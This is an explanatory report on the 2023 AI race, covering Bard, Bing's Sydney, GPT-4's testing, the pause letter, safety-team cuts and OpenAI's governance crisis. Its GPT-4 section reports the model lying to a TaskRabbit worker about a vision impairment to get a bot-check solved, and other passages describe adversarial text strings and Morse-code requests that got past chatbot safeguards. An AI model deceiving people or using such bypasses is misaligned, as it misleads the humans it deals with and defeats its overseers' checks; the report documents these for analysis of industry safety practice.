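Pichai announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft's event. He called it an "experimental conversational A.I. service" and said that "trusted testers" would use it first and the public would follow "in the coming weeks" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). Bard ran on LaMDA, the language model that Google had declined to offer as a public chatbot a few years earlier.

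Pichai had suggested that Bard could explain the discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope to a child, but in Google's promotional video it got a fact about the telescope wrong. Fortune (2023) reported that shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell sharply, and Tercek, in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*, puts the loss at $100 billion in a day.

Investors may have sold Alphabet's shares less because of Bard's false answer than because they feared Google was losing to Microsoft. Microsoft's demonstration also contained elementary mistakes, yet its shares rose 3% as Alphabet's fell. Askell and colleagues hoped that this kind of punishment would make competing companies careful, but if investors were mainly worried about Google falling behind, the drop in Alphabet's share price gave Google a reason to hurry.

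Microsoft had much less to lose than Google, because Bing was a distant second in search. Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called Google the "800-pound gorilla" and hoped to make it "come out and show that they can dance". In *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race*, Meyer (2023) gives Nadella most of the credit for AI's breakneck pace that year.

Microsoft's plans predated ChatGPT. The company invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and in the summer of 2022 Nadella tried OpenAI's newest model, decided that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Employees' warnings predated ChatGPT too. About ten months before Bard's release, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking, according to The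 New York Times. ChatGPT therefore can't explain why Microsoft chose to build a chatbot, and at most explains some of the rush to release it.

### Sydney

Some early users got the Bing chatbot to reveal its internal codename, Sydney. Others found that it behaved very strangely in long conversations.

On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. *Google and Microsoft are in an AI arms race* (Stokel-Walker, 2023) connected the decision to the chatbot's tendency to express infatuation with people who had talked to it for hours. The limit was a quick but crude remedy, since it also prevented long, harmless conversations.

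Both supporters and critics of early release can cite this episode. Microsoft had opened the chatbot to a limited number of people, they found a serious fault, and the company responded within days, which is how releasing in stages is supposed to work. But a tester who kept talking to the chatbot for hours would have had a good chance of finding the fault before launch. Shortly before Google abandoned its slower approach, *Google's Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Kruppa and Schechner, 2023) said in The Wall Street Journal that this approach "could prove to be prudent".

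### The email and the risk review

In March, after Bing's launch, Microsoft technology executive Sam Schillace wrote in an email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to hold back at that moment over problems the company could fix later, The New York Times reported. He argued that the first company to introduce a new kind of product wins in the long run "just because they got started first", and that the lead is sometimes only a matter of weeks.

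This is doubtful as a general rule, given the research that Askell and colleagues cite on how often latecomers do better. The email does show that at least one executive feared coming second, but it is only his opinion, and he sent it too late to have influenced Bing's launch.

One Google employee testing Bard wrote that it was "a pathological liar", and another called it "cringe-worthy". According to Bloomberg, one tester found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and another said that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed it, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

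In March, two reviewers in Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation recommending that Google block the imminent release. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said that she had overruled the evaluation.

Gennai disputes much of this. She told The New York Times that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she sent the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with more training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

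Gennai accepts that she edited the evaluation, and her explanation makes sense only if the reviewers had advised on the launch. The two sides disagree mainly over whether the final version made Bard look more or less dangerous than the original did. Anyone with both versions could settle that. Both accounts would be partly right if she added new risks but described the existing ones as less severe.

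Her defence raises a bigger problem than the editing. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided in December to call new products "experiments" because the public might then forgive their faults. If reviewers had no right to recommend against an experiment, the label also removed an internal check. An experiment with a few hundred volunteers might not need that check, but Bard was about to be released to the public.

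### The companies' defence

Google and Microsoft both said they had limited the first release of their chatbots and built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content. Bing did begin with a restricted group of users, and Bard went to trusted testers six weeks before Google opened it more widely. Google also argued that its internal debate had worked, because it led the company to release Bard as a limited experiment. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

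Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said six years of work on AI ethics had allowed the company to "move nimbly and thoughtfully". She said that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing, and that the company had made the chatbot more accurate by connecting it to search results. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had made much the same argument in February.

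But five current and former employees told The New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow its own guidelines. Three people involved in the work said that ethics experts never got answers about what data OpenAI had used to train its systems. Crampton replied that "key people" had access to the data, so both accounts may be true. Microsoft had begun to break up one of its largest ethics teams in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and laid off the rest of the team in March.

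The critics have their own biases. The New York Times relied on 15 current and former employees and Bloomberg on 18, and people unhappy with their employer are more likely to talk to reporters. The critics' accounts are credible mainly because documents, a recording and Gennai's statements support important parts of them.

In May 2026, Google executive Nick Fox still defended the company's earlier caution. When Smith (2026), in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*, asked him whether Google should have abandoned that caution and released its own products sooner, Fox said that it wouldn't have been right. He had been surprised that people embraced ChatGPT even though it was slow and inaccurate.

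### How much sooner, and at what cost

Google's Bard is the clearest case of competition speeding up a release. Google had kept its chatbots from general release for nearly three years after presenting Meena, but it opened Bard 111 days after ChatGPT appeared. Its managers told staff in December why they were hurrying.

Nobody knows how long Google would have waited to release a chatbot if ChatGPT had not come out. Blake Lemoine, a former Google engineer, told The Washington Post that the company had already planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Lemoine is best known for believing that LaMDA was sentient, so his word alone is weak evidence. If he was right, ChatGPT may have revived a delayed launch more than it created a new one. ChatGPT probably brought OpenAI's own chatbot plans forward by a few months at most, since the company already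 planned to release chatbots with GPT-4 in early 2023. How much it sped up Microsoft's release is unknown.

There is much less evidence of harm. Before Bard's release, Gennai's group warned that chatbots could spread false information, hurt people who became emotionally attached to them and help with mass harassment. After Bing's launch, Microsoft's ethics team worried that users would depend on the chatbot too much or mistake it for a person. These were informed predictions, but the internal records don't identify anyone who was hurt. The dangerous flying and diving advice, for instance, came from employees' tests, and there is no report that anyone followed it.

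It is also unclear how much a delay would have helped. A few more weeks of testing might well have caught Sydney's declarations of love, but would probably not have stopped ChatGPT from making things up. OpenAI said at launch that this was hard to fix, partly because training the model to be more cautious also made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. Two years later, Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, told The Verge that false answers were still a problem.

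## GPT-4, the call for a pause and the case for releasing early

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT and a week before Google opened Bard to the public. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for far longer than the two weeks it had spent preparing ChatGPT, and asked forecasters how the launch would affect the race. The forecasters predicted that delaying the launch would slow the race, but OpenAI went ahead.

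### Seven months of testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the document it published with the model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The date probably marks the end of pre-training, since OpenAI kept adjusting the model until the launch. More than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to law, helped OpenAI look for dangerous behaviour in the model. OpenAI then trained it to refuse harmful requests more often.

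The Alignment Research Center, an outside group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and obtain money and computing power without human help, and found that it could not. But in one test the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment.

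The safety work had measurable results. By OpenAI's own measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content, and scored 19 percentage points higher on a test of avoiding made-up facts. The company designed and tested its safeguards mostly in English, and acknowledged that users could still get around them with cleverly worded requests.

The testing also had gaps. The Alignment Research Center never had access to the final version of GPT-4, which was better at some of the skills the center was testing. OpenAI did its own adversarial testing of the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, though it had tested similar versions earlier.

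Some of the public had already been using GPT-4 before its release. On launch day, Microsoft confirmed that Bing's new chatbot had been running on a version of it for five weeks. The chatbot, also known as Sydney, was therefore running on an early version of GPT-4 when it told users in February that it loved them, while OpenAI was still preparing to release the model safely.

An early version of the system card said OpenAI had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. A later version says six months, with a footnote saying that some safety work began earlier. August to mid-March is about seven months, so the two figures may count from different starting points, but OpenAI doesn't explain the change.

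It is also unclear how much of this time was a delay for safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so OpenAI would have needed some of those months anyway. Before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4 in early 2023, and it kept to that plan, so there is little sign that ChatGPT's success made the launch earlier or later.

### What the forecasters predicted

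OpenAI wrote that it spent months on safety work partly because of "acceleration risk", the danger that a race would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. It recruited people with good records in forecasting competitions to estimate how GPT-4 would affect this risk. It asked them how changing the launch date, the publicity or the way it sold the model would affect specific indicators of acceleration.

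The forecasters predicted that OpenAI could reduce acceleration either by delaying GPT-4 another six months or by publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3, its 2020 model. OpenAI replied that recent launches had shown the limits of quiet publicity, especially when a product gives people easy access to something new. It was almost certainly referring to ChatGPT, which it had presented as a modest research preview. It gave no reason for rejecting the delay.

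This forecast is hard to weigh because OpenAI called the method experimental and didn't publish the size of the expected effect, the indicators or the number of forecasters. The forecasters may also have answered before ChatGPT appeared, when the market was much calmer than it was at GPT-4's release.

By March, rivals had products of their own. The week OpenAI launched GPT-4, Anthropic gave invited users access to its chatbot, Claude, and Google offered its language model PaLM to outside programmers, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Spring*. If OpenAI had held GPT-4 back until September, it would have faced these competitors with an older model. A delay might still have helped, but probably less than it would have before ChatGPT.

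OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. This commitment gave OpenAI no reason to hold back an ordinary product in 2023.

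### Anthropic holds back Claude

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that the chatbot was finished that summer, when the company had about 50 employees. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

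In a podcast that NDTV reported on in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed a release because it worried about starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. He said Anthropic felt free to join the race once another company had started it. Amodei thought the delay had "probably" gained the world a few months and had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

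Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner examined this decision in *Decoding Intentions*, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) published in October 2023. They were interested in how companies and governments can show that they mean what they say about AI. A "costly signal" is a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price, in money, reputation or political support, if it fails to keep its word. They distinguish four kinds:

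- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are part of a commitment from the start, such as the cost of building large test facilities.
- Instalment costs fall due in the future, such as the cost of continuing to verify how AI systems behave.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them over time, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

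Imbrie and colleagues classed Claude's delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up future revenue to show that it took safety seriously. They thought GPT-4's system card was a less successful signal. Researchers found the card useful, but ChatGPT's launch four months earlier, and the resulting rush at Google, overshadowed it. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and her dispute with Sam Altman over the paper preceded the board's attempt to remove him in November 2023.

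The timing weakens this reading, because a signal works only if others can see it. Anthropic published its explanation on 8 March 2023, days before it began offering Claude, so for most of the delay its rivals couldn't have taken it as a promise of restraint.

The Atlantic later reported that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI before the company released ChatGPT. If those rumours helped persuade OpenAI's managers to hurry, Claude contributed to the race even though Anthropic had not yet released it.

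Amodei's "few months" is a reasonable estimate of the time between Claude's completion and ChatGPT's launch, but nobody knows how rivals would have reacted to an earlier Claude. His estimate of what Anthropic lost by waiting is also uncertain, since a company of 50 people might have struggled to serve ChatGPT's audience. Still, Anthropic did lose something, which makes the delay better evidence of caution than a published principle would be. The delay also fits Gan's model, in which one developer's restraint reduces the danger much less than a common rule would.

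### The call for a pause

A week after GPT-4's launch, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". Governments were to impose it if the companies couldn't arrange it quickly.

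The letter proposed that developers and outside experts use the six months to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would then audit. It also called for new regulators, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It didn't ask anyone to withdraw existing products or stop AI research in general.

The letter argued that developers were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators couldn't understand, predict or reliably control, and that unelected technology leaders should not make such major decisions. It quoted OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had arrived.

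Fortune counted more than 1,100 signatures when it reported on the letter on 29 March. The signatories included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most influential AI researchers, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The total eventually reached 31,810. Some early signatures were false because people shared the letter on social media before the institute had a proper way to check names.

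The Future of Life Institute believed that the companies themselves wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, according to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). If that is right, a joint commitment would have relieved the pressure. But each company would have needed a way to check that the others were complying, and none existed. No government imposed a moratorium either.

"More powerful than GPT-4" was also hard to define. The institute suggested setting the limit by the amount of computation used in training. But OpenAI had just refused to publish that figure for GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety, so outsiders couldn't have set the limit without OpenAI's help.

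The pause would also have affected companies unequally, because OpenAI would have had to stop at GPT-4 while any rival still behind could have kept training until it reached the same level. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for others to catch up. If it was wrong, the model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that a smaller lead would have made developers less careful once the race resumed. Strong shared rules could have prevented this, but six months was a short time to write them, and the institute itself expected the full set of reforms to take longer.

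The developers' plans differed. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so a six-month pause might have changed little at the leading company. Google announced in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Musk had registered xAI in early March, before the letter came out. He could have sincerely wanted everyone to stop while preparing to compete if they didn't, but this did little to build trust among rivals.

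Some critics of the industry opposed the letter too. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a paper the letter cited, objected that it focused on imagined future minds instead of the harm companies were already doing to people. The Future of Life Institute replied that it took both concerns seriously.

The institute cited genetic engineering as a precedent. Scientists halted some experiments in the 1970s, and the 1975 Asilomar conference then drew up rules for resuming them. That shows researchers can sometimes agree to stop, but most of those scientists worked at universities and were not competing for customers. Calls to slow down returned in 2026, when the companies had much more money at stake.

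### The argument for releasing in steps

OpenAI's alternative to a long pause was iterative deployment. The argument for it rests on the beliefs that real use reveals faults that testers miss, that society adapts to AI by experiencing it, and that many small steps are safer than one sudden jump.

#### Real use reveals faults

GPT-4 is good evidence that developers learn from real use. OpenAI used false answers reported by ChatGPT's users to train GPT-4 to make up fewer facts. It also used data from earlier models to make GPT-4 harder to trick. Later, a software engineer, Shane Jones, publicly reported that people could get GPT-4 to produce forbidden images by writing their requests in Morse code. Developers would have had difficulty thinking of every such trick in advance.

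The strongest objection to this method is that the first people to meet a fault may be hurt by it, and most of them never agreed to be testers. A developer can also learn a lot without releasing a model to everyone. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking skills, but gave selected companies access so that they could strengthen their defences. A small group won't find everything that millions of users would, but it can find some of the worst faults with fewer people at risk.

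User reports are also much better at catching some faults than others. People can notice and report a wrong date, but it is harder for them to notice that they have become too trusting or are losing a skill, both of which OpenAI listed among GPT-4's risks. Its early studies suggested that the model's cautious wording could itself make people trust it too much. Such effects can take months to develop, and users who are satisfied with the model have no reason to report a problem.

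#### Society adapts

Altman argued in February 2023 that gradual releases give people, governments and institutions time to understand AI and make rules for it. It is hard to regulate a product that nobody outside the company has seen. Italy tested the idea within weeks of GPT-4's release, when its data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting the data used to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that nothing kept young children from using it. A fault on 20 March had also let some users see the titles of other users' conversations and some of their payment details. In response to the order, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

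The ban lasted about four weeks. To end it, OpenAI explained more clearly how it used personal data and gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training. It also let people ask it to delete false information about them, though it said that correcting such information was technically impossible. Italian users had to state that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's permission.

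These gains were modest, since a child could get past the age question by lying and the false answers remained. The episode partly supports Altman's claim, because a regulator saw a product in use, objected and got changes within a month. But OpenAI didn't need experience of the Italian market to think of a privacy form and an age question, and it could have offered both before launch.

The larger difficulty is that people need time between releases to adapt, and GPT-4 followed ChatGPT within the same school year. A teacher who had just redesigned an assignment around the weaknesses of the first model might have had to start again when the second came out.

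#### Small steps and sudden jumps

If developers improve their models in secret for years, the public may suddenly face a system far more capable than any it has seen. Amodei used the word "overhang" for Anthropic's position in 2022, when it had a powerful model it had not released. Regular releases keep this gap small. A pause in training could also lead to a sudden jump, because better chips and methods might allow a larger advance once training resumed.

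But each release also spurs rivals, which can make the steps larger and more frequent. Suppose AI improves by 12 units a year. With one release a year, the public faces a single jump of 12, and with four releases it faces jumps of 3. If the frequent releases push rivals to double the pace of improvement, each of the four jumps becomes 6. That is still half the size of the single jump, but people have to adapt to 24 units in the year instead of 12.

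The real numbers are unknown, but the forecasters advised delaying GPT-4, which implies that this effect matters. Google's response to ChatGPT is a clear example of it. Anyone who argues that early release gives society time therefore also has to account for the time lost to this effect.

### LLaMA and the limits of correction

Releasing in steps also assumes that a developer can correct a mistake. Microsoft could shorten every conversation with Sydney because the model ran on computers Microsoft controlled. Meta lost that ability with LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, which it announced on 24 February 2023. Meta intended to share the models with researchers whose applications it approved.

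About a week later, someone posted a link to the models on the anonymous forum 4chan. Meta could ask websites to remove copies, but it couldn't delete them from people's computers. Within weeks, programmers had a small version running on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest model to follow instructions for less than $600 and called the result Alpaca. They soon took their public demonstration offline, partly because the model made things up, but others could repeat the work.

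Despite the leak, Meta offered the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download in July, and allowed most companies to use it commercially. Meta argued that openness would let more people find and fix faults.

That same month, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published findings that both sides could cite. They used Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers had built from LLaMA, to find strings of odd-looking text that made it answer harmful requests. Finding them required access to the model's parameters, which OpenAI and Google kept secret for their own chatbots. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Bard. OpenAI and Google could block the published strings on their own servers, but nobody could block them in every downloaded copy of Vicuna.

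## Safety staff, money and openness in 2023

AI developers both cut and expanded their safety work in 2023. Microsoft closed an ethics team, and Google and OpenAI became more secretive about their research. But OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI, and Anthropic published the first safety policy setting out which safeguards a developer needs before it trains or releases a more capable model. None of the large developers published what it spent on safety that year, so outsiders can't say whether total spending rose or fell. The cuts mostly affected people who studied products about to be released, while much of the new effort went into preventing future catastrophes.

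### How to measure safety work

The number of safety staff is the easiest figure to learn, because people who lose their jobs talk about it. But an engineer who builds a filter against hate speech may count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another, and a reorganisation can shrink a safety team without anyone leaving. Safety researchers also need computing power to run experiments on large models, but companies rarely reveal how they divide it up.

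The time allowed for safety testing can matter a great deal. Testers had up to six months to examine GPT-4 and found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A two-week test like ChatGPT's might have missed them. But a company that automates its tests, as OpenAI later said it had, can do the same work in less time.

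Outsiders can at least count publications. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, used software to pick out safety research from a large collection of scholarly articles. It estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022, and an update through 2023 found about the same share. The estimate covers universities as well as companies, and counts a cheap paper the same as one that cost millions. It also leaves out companies' unpublished work, so it can't show how competition changed their budgets. Gan's figure of 5% of computing power was an assumption for a model, not a measurement.

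### Microsoft's ethics team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. In 2020 it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team invented a role-playing game in which designers imagined how their products could hurt people. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team to other groups, leaving about seven people. On 6 March 2023 it told them that it was closing the team.

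Platformer obtained audio of a meeting about the October reorganisation. John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, said the pressure from top Microsoft executives Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He said much of the team would move because of that pressure. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he refused, saying "the pressures remain the same".

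This is unusually direct evidence that hurry weakened a safety team. But the meeting took place before ChatGPT came out, so Microsoft wasn't reacting to a rival's chatbot. It had early access to OpenAI's models and wanted to use that advantage. Microsoft later told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year in revenue.

The March layoff is harder to explain because it was part of a round of 10,000 job cuts across Microsoft. Seven salaries can't have made much difference to the company's finances, but a manager who has to cut jobs may start with the people who bring in no revenue, with or without pressure from competitors.

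Montgomery had told the team in October that it was "evolving" and that more of the work was moving into the groups that built the products. After the layoff, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told The New York Times that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Microsoft also said that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its AI principles. Specialists inside a product group may catch problems earlier, but they may find it harder to object to a launch that their own manager wants.

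The team had limited power even before Microsoft closed it. In 2022 it warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written requests, could copy artists' styles so well that its images were almost impossible to tell from the originals. The team suggested blocking requests that named living artists and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without doing either. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the team's concerns.

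Other companies made similar cuts. Twitch, Amazon's video-streaming service, cut its AI ethics team in March 2023, and in November Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI work. Twitter and Meta also laid off trust and safety staff, who mainly deal with abuse on social media. Those layoffs could make it easier for fake images to spread, but they are weak evidence about how carefully developers tested their models.

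### Publishing less

In January 2022, before the race began, Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a professor who worked there part-time, publish a paper arguing that the largest models were more vulnerable to attack and posed unusual privacy risks. He published it through his university instead and resigned from Google in 2023, partly over what he called "research censorship".

The new limits in 2023 covered ordinary research too. In February, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that the company would publish its AI discoveries only after turning them into products, The Washington Post reported. This rule protected Google's lead over competitors, whereas the earlier refusals had mainly protected its reputation.

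OpenAI said in its report on GPT-4 that it was withholding details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge at the time that competition was the more important reason, though he expected safety to matter more later.

*OpenAI* (2024), a transparency report on GPT-4 by the Stanford University research centre CRFM, gave the company no points for disclosure of the size or sources of its training data, the computing power and energy it used, or how long it took to build the model. The report did credit OpenAI for describing how it filtered out erotic text and protected the workers who labelled its data.

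Secrecy doesn't necessarily mean less safety work, and some secrecy is prudent. Meta's loss of control over LLaMA had just shown how quickly a model can spread. But outsiders can't check training data for private information or bias if developers don't disclose what is in it.

### Joint promises and the first safety policies

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have models tested by both their own staff and outsiders before release, share information about risks, guard the models against theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated images and audio. Eight more companies joined in September.

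These promises could have eased the competitive pressure if the companies had trusted one another to keep them. But there were no penalties for breaking them, and most applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and others already on the market. They therefore did little to protect the millions of people using ChatGPT that summer.

Five days later, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research and good practice. In October the forum and several philanthropists announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. This was useful to university researchers, but it was only about a thousandth of the $10 billion that Microsoft had agreed to invest in OpenAI in January. The forum's members also spent money on their own safety teams, so their total spending on safety was higher than their contributions to the fund.

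In September, Anthropic published a safety policy that sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, and to resume only when it had better safeguards. It revised that promise in 2026. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical on their ability to help with cyberattacks, help make weapons of mass destruction, persuade people and act on their own. OpenAI would release a model only if its risks were rated medium or lower with safeguards in place.

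METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first proposed frontier AI safety policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025. Nine described conditions for holding back a release, and eight described conditions for stopping development.

A written threshold is better than a general promise to be careful, because employees and outsiders can notice when a company crosses it. But the company usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results itself. All twelve companies also planned to update their policies. Updates make sense while researchers are still learning about the risks, but they let a company loosen a rule that has become expensive.

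METR found that the most common concerns in developers' safety policies were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. The policies usually did not cover problems such as people relying on false medical advice or becoming attached to a chatbot. Developers had other rules and staff for these, but a company could follow its safety policy and still release a product that caused everyday harms of this kind.

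### OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman

OpenAI had an unusual safeguard against commercial pressure, a non-profit board that controlled the company and could fire its chief executive even if investors objected. On 17 November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

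The directors' later statements are mostly about whether they could believe Altman, although many people had assumed they thought he was moving too fast. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in 2024 that Altman had often given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, so the board could hardly know how well those processes worked. She also said that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT in advance.

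More evidence came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She also said doubts were growing about whether the board had meaningful oversight of the business while the stakes for AI safety were rising. Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, confirmed writing a memo that accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

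Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the testimony most relevant to safety. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She said no when asked whether he had been telling the truth. If Murati is right, Altman misled a senior colleague about a safety check, though her account doesn't establish that the model was dangerous.

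Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). But the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors had good reason to fire Altman.

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker article, the investigation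 produced no written report, so outsiders can't check how the firm reached its conclusions.

Toner's account and the review are compatible. The directors may have concluded that they couldn't supervise safety if they couldn't trust the chief executive, without thinking any particular product was unsafe. The crisis is therefore weak evidence that competition had reduced OpenAI's safety work, and better evidence about whether a board can restrain a company in a race.

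The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they risked losing nearly all the staff by doing so. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and brought him back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Microsoft had already offered Altman a job. Other companies, including the software company Salesforce, were also trying to recruit OpenAI's staff, according to Jones's *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (2023).

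Employees also had money at stake. Investors had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) considered the deal almost certain to fail without Altman. Some employees surely signed out of loyalty, or because everyone around them was signing. Competition for AI researchers made their threat to leave believable, since a rich company was ready to hire them almost at once.

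If OpenAI's non-profit board had not reversed its decision, much of the same team might have built the same technology at Microsoft, where the board had no authority. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. A director who cared only about safety could also have changed sides.

### What became of the 20% pledge

OpenAI made its best-known safety promise four months before the crisis. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company said that, over that period, it would devote to this problem 20% of the computing power, or "compute", it had already secured.

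The promised 20% was smaller than it sounded because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that amounted to 100 units a year and the company's supply then doubled every year, it would have 1,500 units in total over four years. If the promise meant 20 units every year, safety research would get 80 units, or about 5% of the total. If it meant 20 units spread over the four years, the share would be about 1.3%.

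In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites one source who said the team didn't know which reading of the promise was right. But six people familiar with the team's work agreed that it never got close to 20% of even the July 2023 supply. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

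OpenAI could argue that it never meant the pledge for one team, since it wrote in its announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute". It may also have planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year. It never published figures to support either defence, and it didn't respond when Kahn asked for comment. If researchers whose work OpenAI had called critical were short of chips, the company doesn't seem to have honoured the spirit of its promise.

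In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team. It had about 25 members, equal to roughly 3% of OpenAI's staff the previous November, though other employees also worked on safety. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

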